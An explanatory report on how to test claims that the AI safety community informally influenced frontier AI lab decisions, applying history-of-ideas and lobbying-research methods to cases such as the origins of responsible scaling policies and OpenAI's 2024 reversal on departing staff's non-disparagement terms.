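# How to test whether informal outside influence changed a frontier AI lab's decision

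## What a claim of informal influence asserts

Frontier labs are the few companies that train the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, writers, funders and organisers, some of whom work inside the labs, who want to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Most members have no formal say in what any lab builds, but many believe that their essays, conversations, friendships and advice have changed what labs did, and some of the community's critics believe it too. This kind of effect is called informal outside influence. Claims about it are easy to make but hard to check, and people often argue about whether a claim is true before settling what it asserts.

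Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made such a claim on 3 February 2023 about Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who took superhuman AI seriously before almost anyone else and came to expect that it would destroy humanity. In a Twitter post reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023), Altman credited Yudkowsky with doing more than anyone else to accelerate artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI on a par with human understanding. Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when the subject was far outside respectable opinion, and "was critical in the decision to start openai". Yudkowsky had been publicly blaming people like Altman for what he saw as humanity's approaching end, and the newsletter's writer read the post as retaliation.

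"Critical in the decision" could mean any of four things, in rising order of strength:

1. Contact: the people who founded OpenAI had met Yudkowsky's ideas.
2. Adoption: they came to hold those ideas, or some of them, and acted on them.
3. Causation: they did so because of Yudkowsky, and not because of somebody or something else.
4. Dependence: without Yudkowsky they would not have founded OpenAI, or not in 2015, or not in the form they chose.

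Altman's word is decent evidence of contact, since a person usually knows what he has read. Adoption is more complicated. Altman adopted the belief that AGI was possible and important enough to build an organisation around, but plainly not Yudkowsky's view of what happens to people who build it. An influence can also cause a decision without the decision depending on it. If two friends had each been about to talk Altman into the project, the one who spoke first caused the decision, but it didn't depend on that friend, because the other would have persuaded him a week later. Such a decision is overdetermined. Claims of dependence also vary in strength. The claim that OpenAI would never have existed without the influence is much stronger than the claim that it would have started two years later, or as an ordinary company instead of a nonprofit, and evidence for one of these claims need not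 support the others.

People often claim that a decision depended on outside influence but offer evidence only of contact. This gap is harder to see when the same evidence is repeated. Alton's *The end is nigh* tells *Spectator* readers how much Yudkowsky matters, but its evidence about OpenAI is Altman's phrase again, so it doesn't add an independent source.

Altman's claim also doesn't fit the usual definition of influence, which Dür (2008) gives in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* as an actor's ability to shape a decision in line with her preferences. By that definition Yudkowsky had no influence on OpenAI, since he got something he did not want. Some sociologists use a similar restriction, including one quoted in Carvalho (2023), *Sur l'influence en histoire des idées*, who rejects the word wherever an effect is accidental or unintended. For frontier labs, this would exclude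 many of the claims most worth testing. In *What just happened?*, for example, a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021 argues, as a self-reproach, that alignment researchers, who study how to make AI do what its makers intend, played a major part in advancing the capabilities they worried about. A workable definition has to cover claims like this, so this report counts an effect as influence whether or not the person who had it wanted it.

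Influence is informal when it carries no power to compel. A board can dismiss a chief executive, as OpenAI's briefly did with Altman in November 2023. An investor or customer can write conditions into a contract, a foundation can attach terms to a grant, and a legislature can pass a law. These formal means all leave documents behind and give the lab a reason to comply even if it disagrees. Talk, writing, advice and friendship work only by changing what people at the lab believe, want or notice. The boundary between formal and informal influence is not always clear. According to Alton, Yudkowsky helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder, an informal act followed by a formal investment. Someone who gives a lab money and also advises its chief executive over dinner has both kinds of influence, and a claim should specify which one it concerns. An outsider who takes a job at the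 lab no longer counts as an outsider once they start work.

### Five rival explanations

Suppose a lab does what someone in the community urged it to do. This could happen in at least five ways even if the urging did not change the lab's decision.

The lab and its adviser may both have been responding to the same pressure, such as commercial need or the expectation of regulation. Fortune (2024) reported that some of the most effective ways to stop today's language models from using racist language, writing malware or explaining bioweapons came from researchers who were mainly worried about future AGI. Their effect may be smaller than it looks, because a company selling a chatbot does not want it to abuse customers and would have looked for some method anyway. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly.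 *What just happened?* concedes that the safety researchers' papers on RLHF differ very little from what a far-sighted person interested only in capability would have written. Similarly, a lab that expects a law on testing has reason to publish a testing policy first, regardless of who suggested it. Dür and De Bièvre (2008), in *The Question of Interest Group Influence*, describe the equivalent problem in lobbying research, where a group looks stronger than it is whenever public opinion independently pushes the same way.

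The next possibility is independent invention. Around 2018, three proposals were circulating for how people might supervise AI systems too capable for them to check directly: Paul Christiano's iterated amplification, Geoffrey Irving's debate and Jan Leike's recursive reward modelling. *What just happened?* suggests that the three may well be equivalent. Their inventors moved in the same circles and worked on the same problem, so the likeness alone doesn't show who borrowed from whom, or whether anyone borrowed at all. Historians have made the mistake of treating likeness as proof of borrowing. Carvalho recounts how the German jurist Georg Jellinek compared passages and traced the French Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789 to the American states' bills of rights. Émile Boutmy, in Paris, also compared texts and concluded that the source was Rousseau. Each man chose a source that suited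 his own nation. Later research has treated the Declaration as the product of many compromises, with no single source.

Influence can also run from the lab to the community. Labs employ many of the community's most respected members and produce much of the research that the rest read. *What just happened?* reports that in 2021 the OpenAI researcher John Schulman made a case for WebGPT, a model that could browse the web, as a safety project, because a model able to look things up might be more honest. Several safety-minded researchers joined, and WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. The author also admits to having once downvoted a post about the community's silence on AI companies, probably out of fear that the community would alienate OpenAI. If people limit their proposals to what a lab will tolerate, the lab's acceptance of a proposal is poor evidence that they influenced the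 lab.

A lab may also act on a view because it recruited people who already held it, in which case nobody persuaded anybody at the time of the decision. Christiano, for example, had been active since 2010 on the web forum LessWrong, one of the community's main meeting places, years before he worked at OpenAI. Hiring is a rival explanation to persuasion, but it can also be a form of influence. Dür counts the selection of decision-makers among the channels open to interest groups, and warns that a study which looks only for changes of position will miss it, because people chosen for their views have no need to change them. A community that educates a lab's future staff could therefore matter a great deal without ever persuading an executive. Its claim would then be "they hired people we had convinced" rather than "they took our advice", and testing it would require evidence about careers rather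 than meetings.

The last rival explanation is that the lab borrowed outsiders' language without changing its decision. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to make sure people could safely control AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined, and promised it 20 percent of the computing resources the company then had. The safety community had long voiced this worry and used much of the same vocabulary. Within a year OpenAI had disbanded the team, and about half a dozen people familiar with its work told Fortune (2024) that it never received the promised computing power. These sources are anonymous, and some may have had grievances, but their accounts agree. The team did exist and do research, but anyone who had counted the pledge as a success for outside persuasion would have had to withdraw most of that claim by May 2024.

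If the lab only borrowed the language, it repeated the idea without acting on it. Under the other four rival explanations, the lab did act, but for reasons other than the claimed influence. Ruling out one explanation doesn't rule out the rest, so "they even used our terminology" and "they had no commercial reason to do it" are both incomplete defences.

### Skinner's conditions

For more than half a century, historians of ideas have disagreed about what it takes to show influence, and much of the disagreement goes back to Quentin Skinner's *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas* (1969). As historians now usually cite them, Skinner's conditions for saying that one author influenced another are that the second author knew the first one's work, could not have found the idea anywhere else, and could not have reached it alone. Skinner's original list required a genuine similarity of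 doctrine instead of knowledge of the work. Skinner argued that the supposed influences of Hobbes on Locke and of Bolingbroke on Burke fail such a strict test.

Altman's claim holds up fairly well at first, since by his own account he knew Yudkowsky's work. Whether he could have found the idea of building AGI elsewhere depends on how many people were discussing it. In an interview that Fortune (2025) quoted, Altman said it is "impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014" and recalled that people were afraid to talk to him because he wanted to start an AGI effort. The fewer sources an idea has, the more likely it is that any one of them supplied it, though a founder has his own reasons to remember the idea as unpopular. DeepMind was already pursuing AGI by then, and Altman could have picked up the ambition from its example. But if he is right that Yudkowsky helped DeepMind get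 funding, this alternative source leads partly back to Yudkowsky. Altman could also have reached the idea alone, since machines that think like people had been a staple of science fiction for decades. It is hard to imagine what evidence could prove that an ambitious Silicon Valley investor was incapable of thinking of it unaided.

Skinner admitted that this last condition is very hard to satisfy. Hyrkkänen (1983), in *Vaikuteanalyysi ja sen vaihtoehdot aatehistoriallisessa tutkimuksessa*, goes further and holds that nobody can in practice prove intellectual influence. The case he works through resembles arguments about AI labs. Eduard Bernstein, a prominent German Marxist, came to London in 1888 and started attending lectures at the Fabian Society, whose members wanted to reach socialism by gradual reform. By the late 1890s he was arguing for much the same thing. His friend Friedrich Engels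 had worried about the company he kept, and Karl Kautsky tried to persuade him to move to Switzerland or, preferably, America. When the dispute broke out in the German party, both the proud Fabians and Bernstein's disgusted opponents pointed to the society's part in it.

Scholars later sided with both. They could show that the doctrines were alike, that the Fabians had come first, and that Bernstein had sat in their audience, but they could not rule out other sources. One of them, Bo Gustafsson, had shown that many people in Europe held views like Bernstein's before he did. Another, Herbert Frei, allowed that Bernstein might have turned reformist without meeting a Fabian, but still asked how much the Fabians had influenced him. Bernstein repeatedly denied that they had. The scholars attributed his denials to political convenience, which may be true, but it meant that no answer he gave could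 have counted in his favour. Hyrkkänen prefers the common-cause explanation, that Bernstein and the Fabians faced the same problems and arrived at similar answers.

He also objects that even a proven influence doesn't explain why the person took up that idea and not the many others in circulation. This objection applies with some force to frontier labs, which receive a great deal of advice and ignore most of it. Anyone who claims that one piece of advice influenced a lab should explain why that piece did, and the explanation will often involve something the lab already wanted.

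Some historians still try to trace influence. The medievalist Francis Oakley set out to show that conciliar theory, the late medieval doctrine that a general council of the church could overrule a pope, influenced constitutional thought as late as seventeenth-century England. He found that two sixteenth-century writers, John Major and Jacques Almain, had passed the doctrine on, and that it later appeared among French Protestants and then in English debates. Fasolt (2001), in *Voluntarism and Conciliarism in the Work of Francis Oakley*, judges the route from the Council of Constance to the English revolution of 1688 to be "securely mapped". Such a chain is strong evidence of contact and adoption at every link, but much weaker evidence of dependence, because a country in dispute with its king might have found arguments against kings elsewhere. The debate continues in a British Academy volume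 edited by Blau, *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas and Beyond*, which reconsiders Skinner's essay and ends with his rejoinder. Skinner himself has named the philosopher R. G. Collingwood as a major influence on his thinking.

The conditions are more useful for identifying which facts matter than as a standard that every claim must meet, because no claim of influence would meet it. Evidence that an idea had few other sources, or that people at the lab had worked on the problem without success before they read a certain essay, makes a claim more probable without proving it. Evidential tests can estimate how much more probable.

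### Three approaches from the study of lobbying

Political scientists face a similar problem when they ask whether lobbyists changed a law, and they have more experience than historians in studying living people. Dür groups their methods into three types.

Process tracing follows the causal chain one step at a time: what the group wanted, whom it reached, how those people responded, and what they then decided. Maria Green Cowles used it to argue that a club of European industrialists had helped to bring about the Single European Act of the 1980s. Her evidence was the club's access to decision-makers, the reappearance of its ideas in their decisions, and the timing. The method's main weakness is that some link in the chain nearly always lacks a document or a witness. A strict researcher will then treat the missing evidence as proof that there was no influence, especially where the lobbying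 happened in private. Dür therefore expects process tracing to underestimate influence. The method also has no clear standard for judging how much influence a group had. In one case study, a forum of oil companies got what it wanted when it stopped the EU from setting up a compensation fund for oil pollution, but the researcher still rated it as not particularly influential because the questions were technical.

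The second method, attributed influence, surveys the groups themselves, their rivals or expert observers about who has influence. Surveys are cheap and can in principle cover every channel at once, including private friendships. But they measure perceived influence, which may differ from actual influence. On European trade policy, for example, campaigners and business lobbyists each complain about the other's power. Experts may simply repeat what everybody believes or what they have read in earlier studies. Altman's post is also evidence of attributed influence, but from only one person.

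Preference attainment ignores the process and compares the outcome with what each group wanted. In a version by Gerald Schneider and Konstantin Baltz, a group's influence is the distance by which a ministry moved towards it:

influence = |P − D₀| − |P − D₁|

Here P is the group's ideal position, D₀ the ministry's position at the start and D₁ its position at the end. Suppose a group wants a lab to test its models for ten dangerous capabilities, and the lab tests for two before the group's campaign and six after it. The distance has fallen from eight to four, so the group scores four. It would score the same if the lab had made the change to please a large customer and had never heard of the campaign. This is the method's main weakness, and it is why Dür expects the method to overestimate influence. Measures that rank groups by how close they ended up to the outcome also penalise groups with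 extreme aims. One such measure, applied to the 1992 climate convention, gave the United States less influence than Japan. If Altman's story is true, the formula gives Yudkowsky a negative score for having played a critical role.

Because process tracing and preference attainment are biased in opposite directions, Dür recommends using more than one method on the same case. He also admits that there is no agreed way to proceed when the methods disagree.

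### Why labs are harder than legislatures

All three approaches were developed to study legislatures, where researchers can find many recorded cases. In the United States lobbyists must register, so one large project could pick 98 issues by asking randomly chosen lobbyists what they had worked on most recently. In Brussels a public database listed every proposal that the European Commission sent to the Council and the Parliament. With enough cases, mistakes about individual ones tend to cancel out, and a researcher can say something about the usual effect of lobbying without being sure of its effect on any particular law.

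The disputed decisions at labs include founding a company, releasing a model, adopting a safety policy and promising a team computing power. They are few and differ widely, so errors in assessing them have little chance to cancel out. Few people take part in each decision, and they tend to be one another's friends, former colleagues or competitors, so hardly any witness is both informed and disinterested. Small numbers do have one advantage. Dür notes that a researcher studying a few cases can come to know nearly all the forces at work, and a lab has only a small group of founders.

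The public record contains even less. No register lists who advised a lab or which proposals its leaders considered. Even the Brussels database omitted proposals that lobbying had stopped before the Commission reached a decision, and Dür points out that this hides influence. Nearly everything that labs consider is missing from the public record in the same way. If a friend's warning persuaded an executive not to train a model, outsiders may never learn that the model was under discussion.

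Confidentiality puts much of the remaining evidence out of reach. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, described to Fortune a "chilling effect" on people there who tried to publish research on AI's risks, and the growing influence of the company's communications side. Internal documents may also go unpublished. Around 2018, while still at OpenAI, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, wrote a long memo arguing for what he called the "big blob of compute" hypothesis, that most progress in AI would come from sheer computing power. According to *What just happened?*, he never released it. Anyone who wants to know whether an outsider's essay on the same theme shaped OpenAI's thinking, or the reverse, would need to start with that memo.

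## Dating how an idea reached the labs

Outsiders can rarely read a lab's memos, but they can usually find out when a lab first said something in public and who had said it before. Putting those dates in order is the way to test a claim of influence that takes the least work, but it is easy to get wrong, because people usually have an idea for some time before they publish it, and labs usually decide some time before they make an announcement.

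### Building a timeline

Dating an idea starts with stating it in one sentence, precisely enough for a stranger to judge whether a document contains it. "Labs should take safety seriously" is too vague, because nobody could establish who said it first. A better example is the idea behind responsible scaling policies (RSPs), in which a lab publicly ties further development or release of its models to tests for dangerous capabilities and to matching safeguards. A testable version would be that a developer should announce in advance which capabilities its safeguards could not handle, test its models for them, and stop building or releasing stronger models if the capabilities arrive before the safeguards do. If the sentence leaves out the part about stopping, the idea is older and many more people can claim it, whereas adding Anthropic's numbered safety levels, which the company modelled loosely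 on the US government's rules for handling dangerous germs, narrows the claim to Anthropic alone.

The next step is to find the earliest dated statements of the idea, in talks, drafts and acknowledgements as well as finished papers. A publication date shows only that the author had the idea by then, and even that date needs checking. In 2023 Beth Barnes led METR, then called ARC Evals, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. She set out her plans in a talk, *Safety evaluations and standards for AI* (2023), at an effective altruism conference in late February. A reading list on the movement's web forum, *AI evaluations and standards*, dates the talk to 20 March. Anthropic published a similar plan on 8 March, so the reading list's date makes Anthropic's plan look earlier than the talk. Web pages can also change after publication. METR edited its main post on responsible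 scaling policies (RSPs) a month after publishing it, and rewrote a paragraph about regulation because readers had complained. Anyone who quotes the post as evidence of what METR thought in September 2023 should therefore look up the original version.

The investigator then needs two dates for each lab, when it first used the idea privately and when it first used it publicly. The private date usually has to be inferred from joint papers, thanks in a footnote, or testimony. Finally, the investigator should record other events in the interval that might have pushed the lab the same way, such as a bill, a scandal, a summit or a competitor's announcement.

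The order of events is much more useful for refuting a claim of influence than for supporting one. An essay published in June cannot have caused a decision made in May, although the essayist may have influenced it by explaining the idea to a lab's founder over dinner in March. If the essay came out before the decision, influence is possible, but so are commercial pressure, independent invention and most of the other rival explanations. It helps to give each party a window, from the earliest date it could plausibly have had the idea to the date it published. If two windows overlap, the order of publication does not show who had the idea first.

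### Who had the idea of RSPs

Anthropic published its RSP on 19 September 2023, and METR published its general proposal for such policies on 26 September. A historian with only those two dates would probably conclude that METR had taken one company's policy and recommended it to everyone else.

The documents suggest that the idea began outside Anthropic. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) describes its commitments as in the spirit of a framework that METR and Paul Christiano were already developing. In its announcement, the company credits METR with "originating and spearheading" that framework and says that the framework inspired its own approach. A week later, in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, METR acknowledged Christiano for much of the content and design, and thanked Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with framing and language. Karnofsky, a co-founder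 of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he worked with METR in 2023 to develop and pitch the idea.

By crediting outsiders, Anthropic gave up the chance to say it had invented a policy it hoped competitors would copy, although companies also gain something by appearing to follow independent experts. It gave the credit on the day of publication, before anyone had begun to argue over it. That makes the acknowledgement better evidence than a recollection three years later. It is less clear how independent of Anthropic these outsiders were. Karnofsky is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei, and took a full-time job there in January 2025.

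Most of the testable sentence had already appeared in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety*, published on 8 March 2023, six months before the policy. In it, the company said that it planned to make "externally legible commitments" to develop models past a certain capability threshold only if it could meet safety standards, and to let an independent organisation evaluate its models. Barnes had described something close to this less than two weeks earlier, suggesting that labs might agree to apply a defined safeguard once a model reached a defined level of danger. She planned to write a good set of standards, get some "friendly labs" to sign up, and then ask governments to make the standards compulsory.

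Barnes's talk is useful evidence because she stated her target before any lab had met it. People who claim credit afterwards can pick whichever of their many proposals a lab adopted. But METR was testing models for Anthropic and OpenAI by then, so Barnes may have known what a friendly lab was willing to sign.

By May 2023 the people who shared the idea had become hard to divide into insiders and outsiders. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) argued that sufficiently worrying test results should lead a developer to delay a training run or pause one in progress. Its authors included Christiano, Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Daniel Kokotajlo, who was then at OpenAI. The LessWrong post *Safety standards* proposes rules made up of a trigger and an obligation. Its writer admitted being unable to tell which of the post's ideas were new, because most of the discussion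 in this period had been private.

The windows for METR and Anthropic therefore overlap, so we can't tell from the dates who thought of RSPs first. The two were certainly in contact, and METR very likely shaped the details, since Anthropic says it consulted METR and Christiano on its tests for whether a model could copy itself and survive without human help. The claim that Anthropic would have had no such policy without METR is much weaker, because Anthropic had announced the outline in March, though that outline may have come out of earlier conversations with the same people.

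### Governments as a rival cause

Some of the pressure on the labs came from governments. In September 2023 the British Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading AI companies to set out their safety policies before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The request covered nine areas, with "responsible capability scaling" listed first. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta published their policies on 27 October, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The government's description of responsible capability scaling matches the testable sentence almost exactly. A company would say beforehand what risks it would watch for and at what level of dangerous capability it would slow down or pause.

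The request alone might have prompted Anthropic's policy, and the company's reply doesn't settle whether it did. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, one of the answers it sent in a letter of 5 October, Anthropic writes that it is heartened by the British government's support for the idea, agrees that such a protocol is key, and would like every frontier developer to adopt one. The next sentence begins "This motivated the publication" of the RSP on 19 September. "This" could refer to the government's support or to Anthropic's own convictions. Anthropic was writing for the government, which would probably have preferred the first reading.

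About 13 September, six days before Anthropic's policy appeared, California State Senator Scott Wiener's office issued a press release titled *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*. It said that his bill would require labs to practise "responsible scaling" and that the bill's drafters had consulted the Alignment Research Center, then METR's parent organisation. It also quoted the center's founder, Christiano, who had joined the advisory board of the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce that month.

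Government pressure is a weaker rival explanation if METR's circle persuaded both Anthropic and the officials who then pressed Anthropic, because the two causes would have the same origin. Influence that reached the lab through a ministry would be partly formal, and people who count only their conversations with lab staff would miss it. The British government also borrowed from the companies, since it noted in October that several were already putting responsible capability scaling into practice.

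### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Seoul

OpenAI announced its version on 26 October 2023, a month after METR's post. *Frontier risk and preparedness* introduced a new team and announced plans for a "Risk-Informed Development Policy". OpenAI presented its progress on frontier safety as part of its contribution to the British summit. The policy appeared on 18 December as the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). Under the framework, OpenAI would grade each model from "low" to "critical" in four categories of risk, release only models that scored "medium" or lower after safeguards, and continue developing only those that scored "high" or lower. The framework recognised other organisations for publishing Responsible Scaling Policies, with a link to METR's post.

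Google DeepMind did not publish its framework until 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit opened. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) set out protocols for spotting capabilities that could cause severe harm. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, found the document disappointing and hoped that DeepMind had just been rushing to have something ready for the summit. Dafoe had helped write the May 2023 paper, so the late publication doesn't show that the company had only recently heard of the idea.

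At Seoul on 21 May, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The UK Government reported that they had also committed to "not develop or deploy" a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they set. OpenAI said the commitments aligned with steps it had already taken, and it had indeed published its policy five months earlier, so the commitments cannot have caused that policy. They could well have caused Meta's, which LessWrong's *Responsible Scaling Policies*, a dated index of posts, dates to 3 February 2025, a week before the French summit.

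| Lab | Knew of the idea no later than | First public plan or statement | First full policy | Nearby government event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | March 2023 | 8 March 2023 | 19 September 2023 | British request, September 2023 |
| OpenAI | May 2023 | 26 October 2023 | 18 December 2023 | Bletchley summit, November 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2023 | 27 October 2023 | 17 May 2024 | Seoul summit, May 2024 |
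| Meta | October 2023 | 27 October 2023 | 3 February 2025 | French summit, February 2025 |

All four policies appeared within about seven weeks of a government event, so governments very probably affected when the labs published. The timing doesn't show who influenced the policies' content. METR has a stronger claim to that influence, because its people had described the content before any of these events.

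### Matching the words

Vocabulary can help when dates do not. Text matching looks for wording that two documents share and that their writers are unlikely to have chosen independently. A simple program splits each document into overlapping runs of perhaps five words, counts the runs that appear in both, and gives less weight to those that are common in other writing on the subject. Under this weighting, an odd phrase with its own abbreviation counts for a lot, while "large language models" counts for nothing.

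METR's post of September 2023 used a distinctive phrase, "autonomous replication and adaptation" (ARA), for a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles. A month later OpenAI listed "Autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA)" among the four risks that its new team would track. It is extremely unlikely that OpenAI's staff came up with the same four words and abbreviation on their own. But they may not have got the phrase from the post, because METR had already tested GPT-4 for this ability before OpenAI released the model in March 2023. The match is therefore excellent evidence of contact between the two organisations, but it gives little indication of which contact mattered.

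OpenAI's October wording did not last. The December framework put autonomous replication and adaptation under a broader heading, "model autonomy", and OpenAI dropped the name "Risk-Informed Development Policy". A program that compared only the final documents would find weaker evidence of influence than one that included the October announcement. A search for labs with a "responsible scaling policy" would miss both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which each adopted most of the idea under a different name. Counting words can also overstate influence, as a search of OpenAI's Superalignment announcement for the safety community's vocabulary would have done.

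Shared wording may also come from a third party. Google DeepMind said that its framework followed the approach of "Responsible Capability Scaling", which is the British government's term. That term adds one word to METR's "responsible scaling", so the government may have borrowed it from METR. But METR's own post cites Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, among the people who were already discussing responsible scaling. Text matching can show that these documents are related, but it can't show who borrowed from whom unless somebody also has the drafts.

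### What version 3.0 removed

Timelines of influence usually end when a lab adopts an idea, but the lab may later drop or change it. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed the company to pause the scaling of its models, or delay releasing them, whenever it could not comply with the safety procedures for the next level. Version 3.0, introduced on 24 February 2026, dropped the implied promise that Anthropic would pause even if nobody else did. *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) consists largely of a safety roadmap, regular risk reports with outside review, and recommendations for the whole industry, with an appendix on commitments that relate to competitors.

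Karnofsky led the rewriting and says he had pushed for it for about a year. He says a voluntary pause was never a core aim of the people who devised RSPs, and that they wanted to give companies a reason to hurry with safeguards, try out practices that regulators might later require, and build agreement about the risks. The documents from 2023 only partly support this. METR's post included an escape clause that might let a developer continue if less careful competitors were racing ahead and the developer had exhausted other ways of stopping them. But the post also listed readiness to pause among the key components of a good RSP. On 14 October 2023, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, published an essay titled *RSPs are pauses done right*. Karnofsky concedes that it was easy to get the impression of a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

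Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment after twenty-nine months. At the time, according to Karnofsky, its leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to have the required security ready by then without halting development, perhaps for years. A promise that a company drops when keeping it is about to require a large sacrifice is weak evidence of influence over what the company does. Karnofsky replies that a lone pause would have achieved little, since the evidence of danger would probably have been too ambiguous to persuade anyone else to stop. He may be right, but anyone who claimed in 2023 to have got Anthropic to promise a pause should now add when the promise ended.

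Other parts of the idea have lasted better. Anthropic still tests its models against defined dangers and publishes the results. Karnofsky credits the old policy with real changes in the company's safeguards, and Anthropic had revised the new one four more times by 8 July 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, says that frameworks of this kind served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Barnes had described a similar route, from friendly labs to compulsory rules, in February 2023.

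The reversal is also hard to count as a defeat for outsiders, because Karnofsky, one of the people who had pitched the original policy from outside, was now rewriting it from inside. He may have brought his influence into the company, or the company may have changed his mind, and the dates fit both explanations.

### When timing is informative

Influence is much easier to trace in OpenAI's treatment of departing staff in May 2024 than in the history of RSPs, which had overlapping causes spread over many months. On 17 May, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo had said publicly that he gave up a large sum by leaving without signing. The next day Altman wrote that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the equity provision,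 and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. On 22 May Vox published company documents signed by senior executives, including Altman, that cast doubt on his statement that he hadn't known. By 24 May news organisations were reporting a memo in which OpenAI released former employees from their non-disparagement obligations, except where these were mutual.

The order of events is only part of why this sequence is persuasive. OpenAI had kept the terms in place through many earlier departures, then within a week gave up exactly what the reports had described. A likelihood ratio measures the strength of such evidence by dividing its probability if a claim is true by its probability if a rival claim is true. Suppose that OpenAI had a one in a hundred chance of releasing its former staff in any given week without the reports, and a one in three chance with them. The ratio is about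 33, which strongly supports the claim that the reports caused the release. Now suppose that Anthropic, which had announced its plans in March 2023, had a 60 percent chance of publishing a policy by the end of September without any pitch from METR, and an 80 percent chance with one. That ratio is only 1.3. These numbers are invented, but any plausible ones would still show a clear difference between the two cases.

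There are still rival explanations. Altman said that his team had already been fixing the exit paperwork for about a month, but he said so only after the story had broken. If he was right, OpenAI might have stopped using the clauses anyway, though that doesn't explain why it released people who had already signed. Other embarrassments that week, including the resignations of the two leaders of the Superalignment team and a dispute with the actress Scarlett Johansson over a voice that resembled hers, may have made the company more willing to give way. The timing supports the claim that publicity changed the decision, but dates can't show how much of the credit belongs to Piper, the former employees who talked to her, Kokotajlo or the readers who were outraged.

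### Multiple discovery

When a lab acts on an idea long after an outsider proposed it, independent invention becomes a serious alternative explanation. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including the calculus, the telegraph and the steamboat. They argued that once a culture has the parts an invention needs and enough able people, someone will put the parts together, and often several people will.

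Robert Merton took the argument further in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961). He and Elinor Barber had examined 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 had two discoverers and the rest had between three and nine. Merton proposed that multiples are the normal pattern in science and that discoveries made by only one person need explaining. He thought many of these would have become multiples, but scientists usually drop their work when they learn that someone else has already published the result. He added that his own theory was a multiple, since many earlier writers had reached it independently.

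Merton's point about work cut short is a problem for anyone who claims to have given a lab an idea. Once METR had published a template for RSPs, no lab had any reason to finish inventing its own, so the lack of a second inventor doesn't show that nobody else would have come up with the idea. Most of the parts were also already available in 2023. Biologists used graded safety levels, aircraft makers tested their products before sale, and every lab could see its models getting more capable.

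The comparison has limits. The number of multiples depends on how loosely one describes the invention, and the several inventors of "the steamboat" built rather different boats. Choosing the testable sentence raises the same difficulty. Independent discovery also requires that the discoverers did not talk to each other, whereas the people who worked on RSPs talked constantly and wrote papers together. Most importantly, Ogburn, Thomas and Merton studied who would have had an idea, but a lab also has to act on it and give something up to do so. Even if somebody was bound to think of RSPs, Anthropic was not necessarily bound to adopt them in 2023.

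### The capability-limits proposal of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a lab would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they suggested measuring this with perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. The idea of using perplexity came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

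People in the safety community had asked for agreed limits for years, and some will surely feel that OpenAI finally listened. The dated antecedents are these:

- **24 February 2023, inside OpenAI.** Altman wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that the most advanced efforts might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of the computing power they used for new models.
- **Late February 2023, outside.** Barnes argued that a standard to which every lab had agreed would relieve each of them of the fear that another would do something dangerous first.
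- **22 March 2023, outside.** An open letter from the Future of Life Institute, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, called on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.
- **22 May 2023, inside OpenAI.** In *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested that the leading efforts could agree to limit how fast frontier capability grew each year.
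- **26 September 2023, outside.** METR proposed thresholds that a developer should pass only with adequate protections, though each developer would set its own.
- **21 May 2024, governments and companies.** OpenAI and fifteen other companies accepted at Seoul that some levels of risk should stop them from developing a model.

Altman and Brockman had signed the closest antecedent themselves three and a half years earlier, so they may have needed no persuading in 2026. The open letter can't have given Altman the idea of agreed limits, because he had published a form of it 26 days before the letter. He could still have got the idea from private conversations with people in the community, who had been discussing how to slow down a race between labs long before 2023.

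Text matching offers little help here because the distinctive part of the proposal, its use of perplexity, appears in none of these earlier proposals, and OpenAI credits it to its own chief scientist. Outsiders had proposed only the general parts, which several people could have thought of separately. The timeline also doesn't show why Altman and Brockman returned to the idea in November 2026 rather than a year earlier or later.

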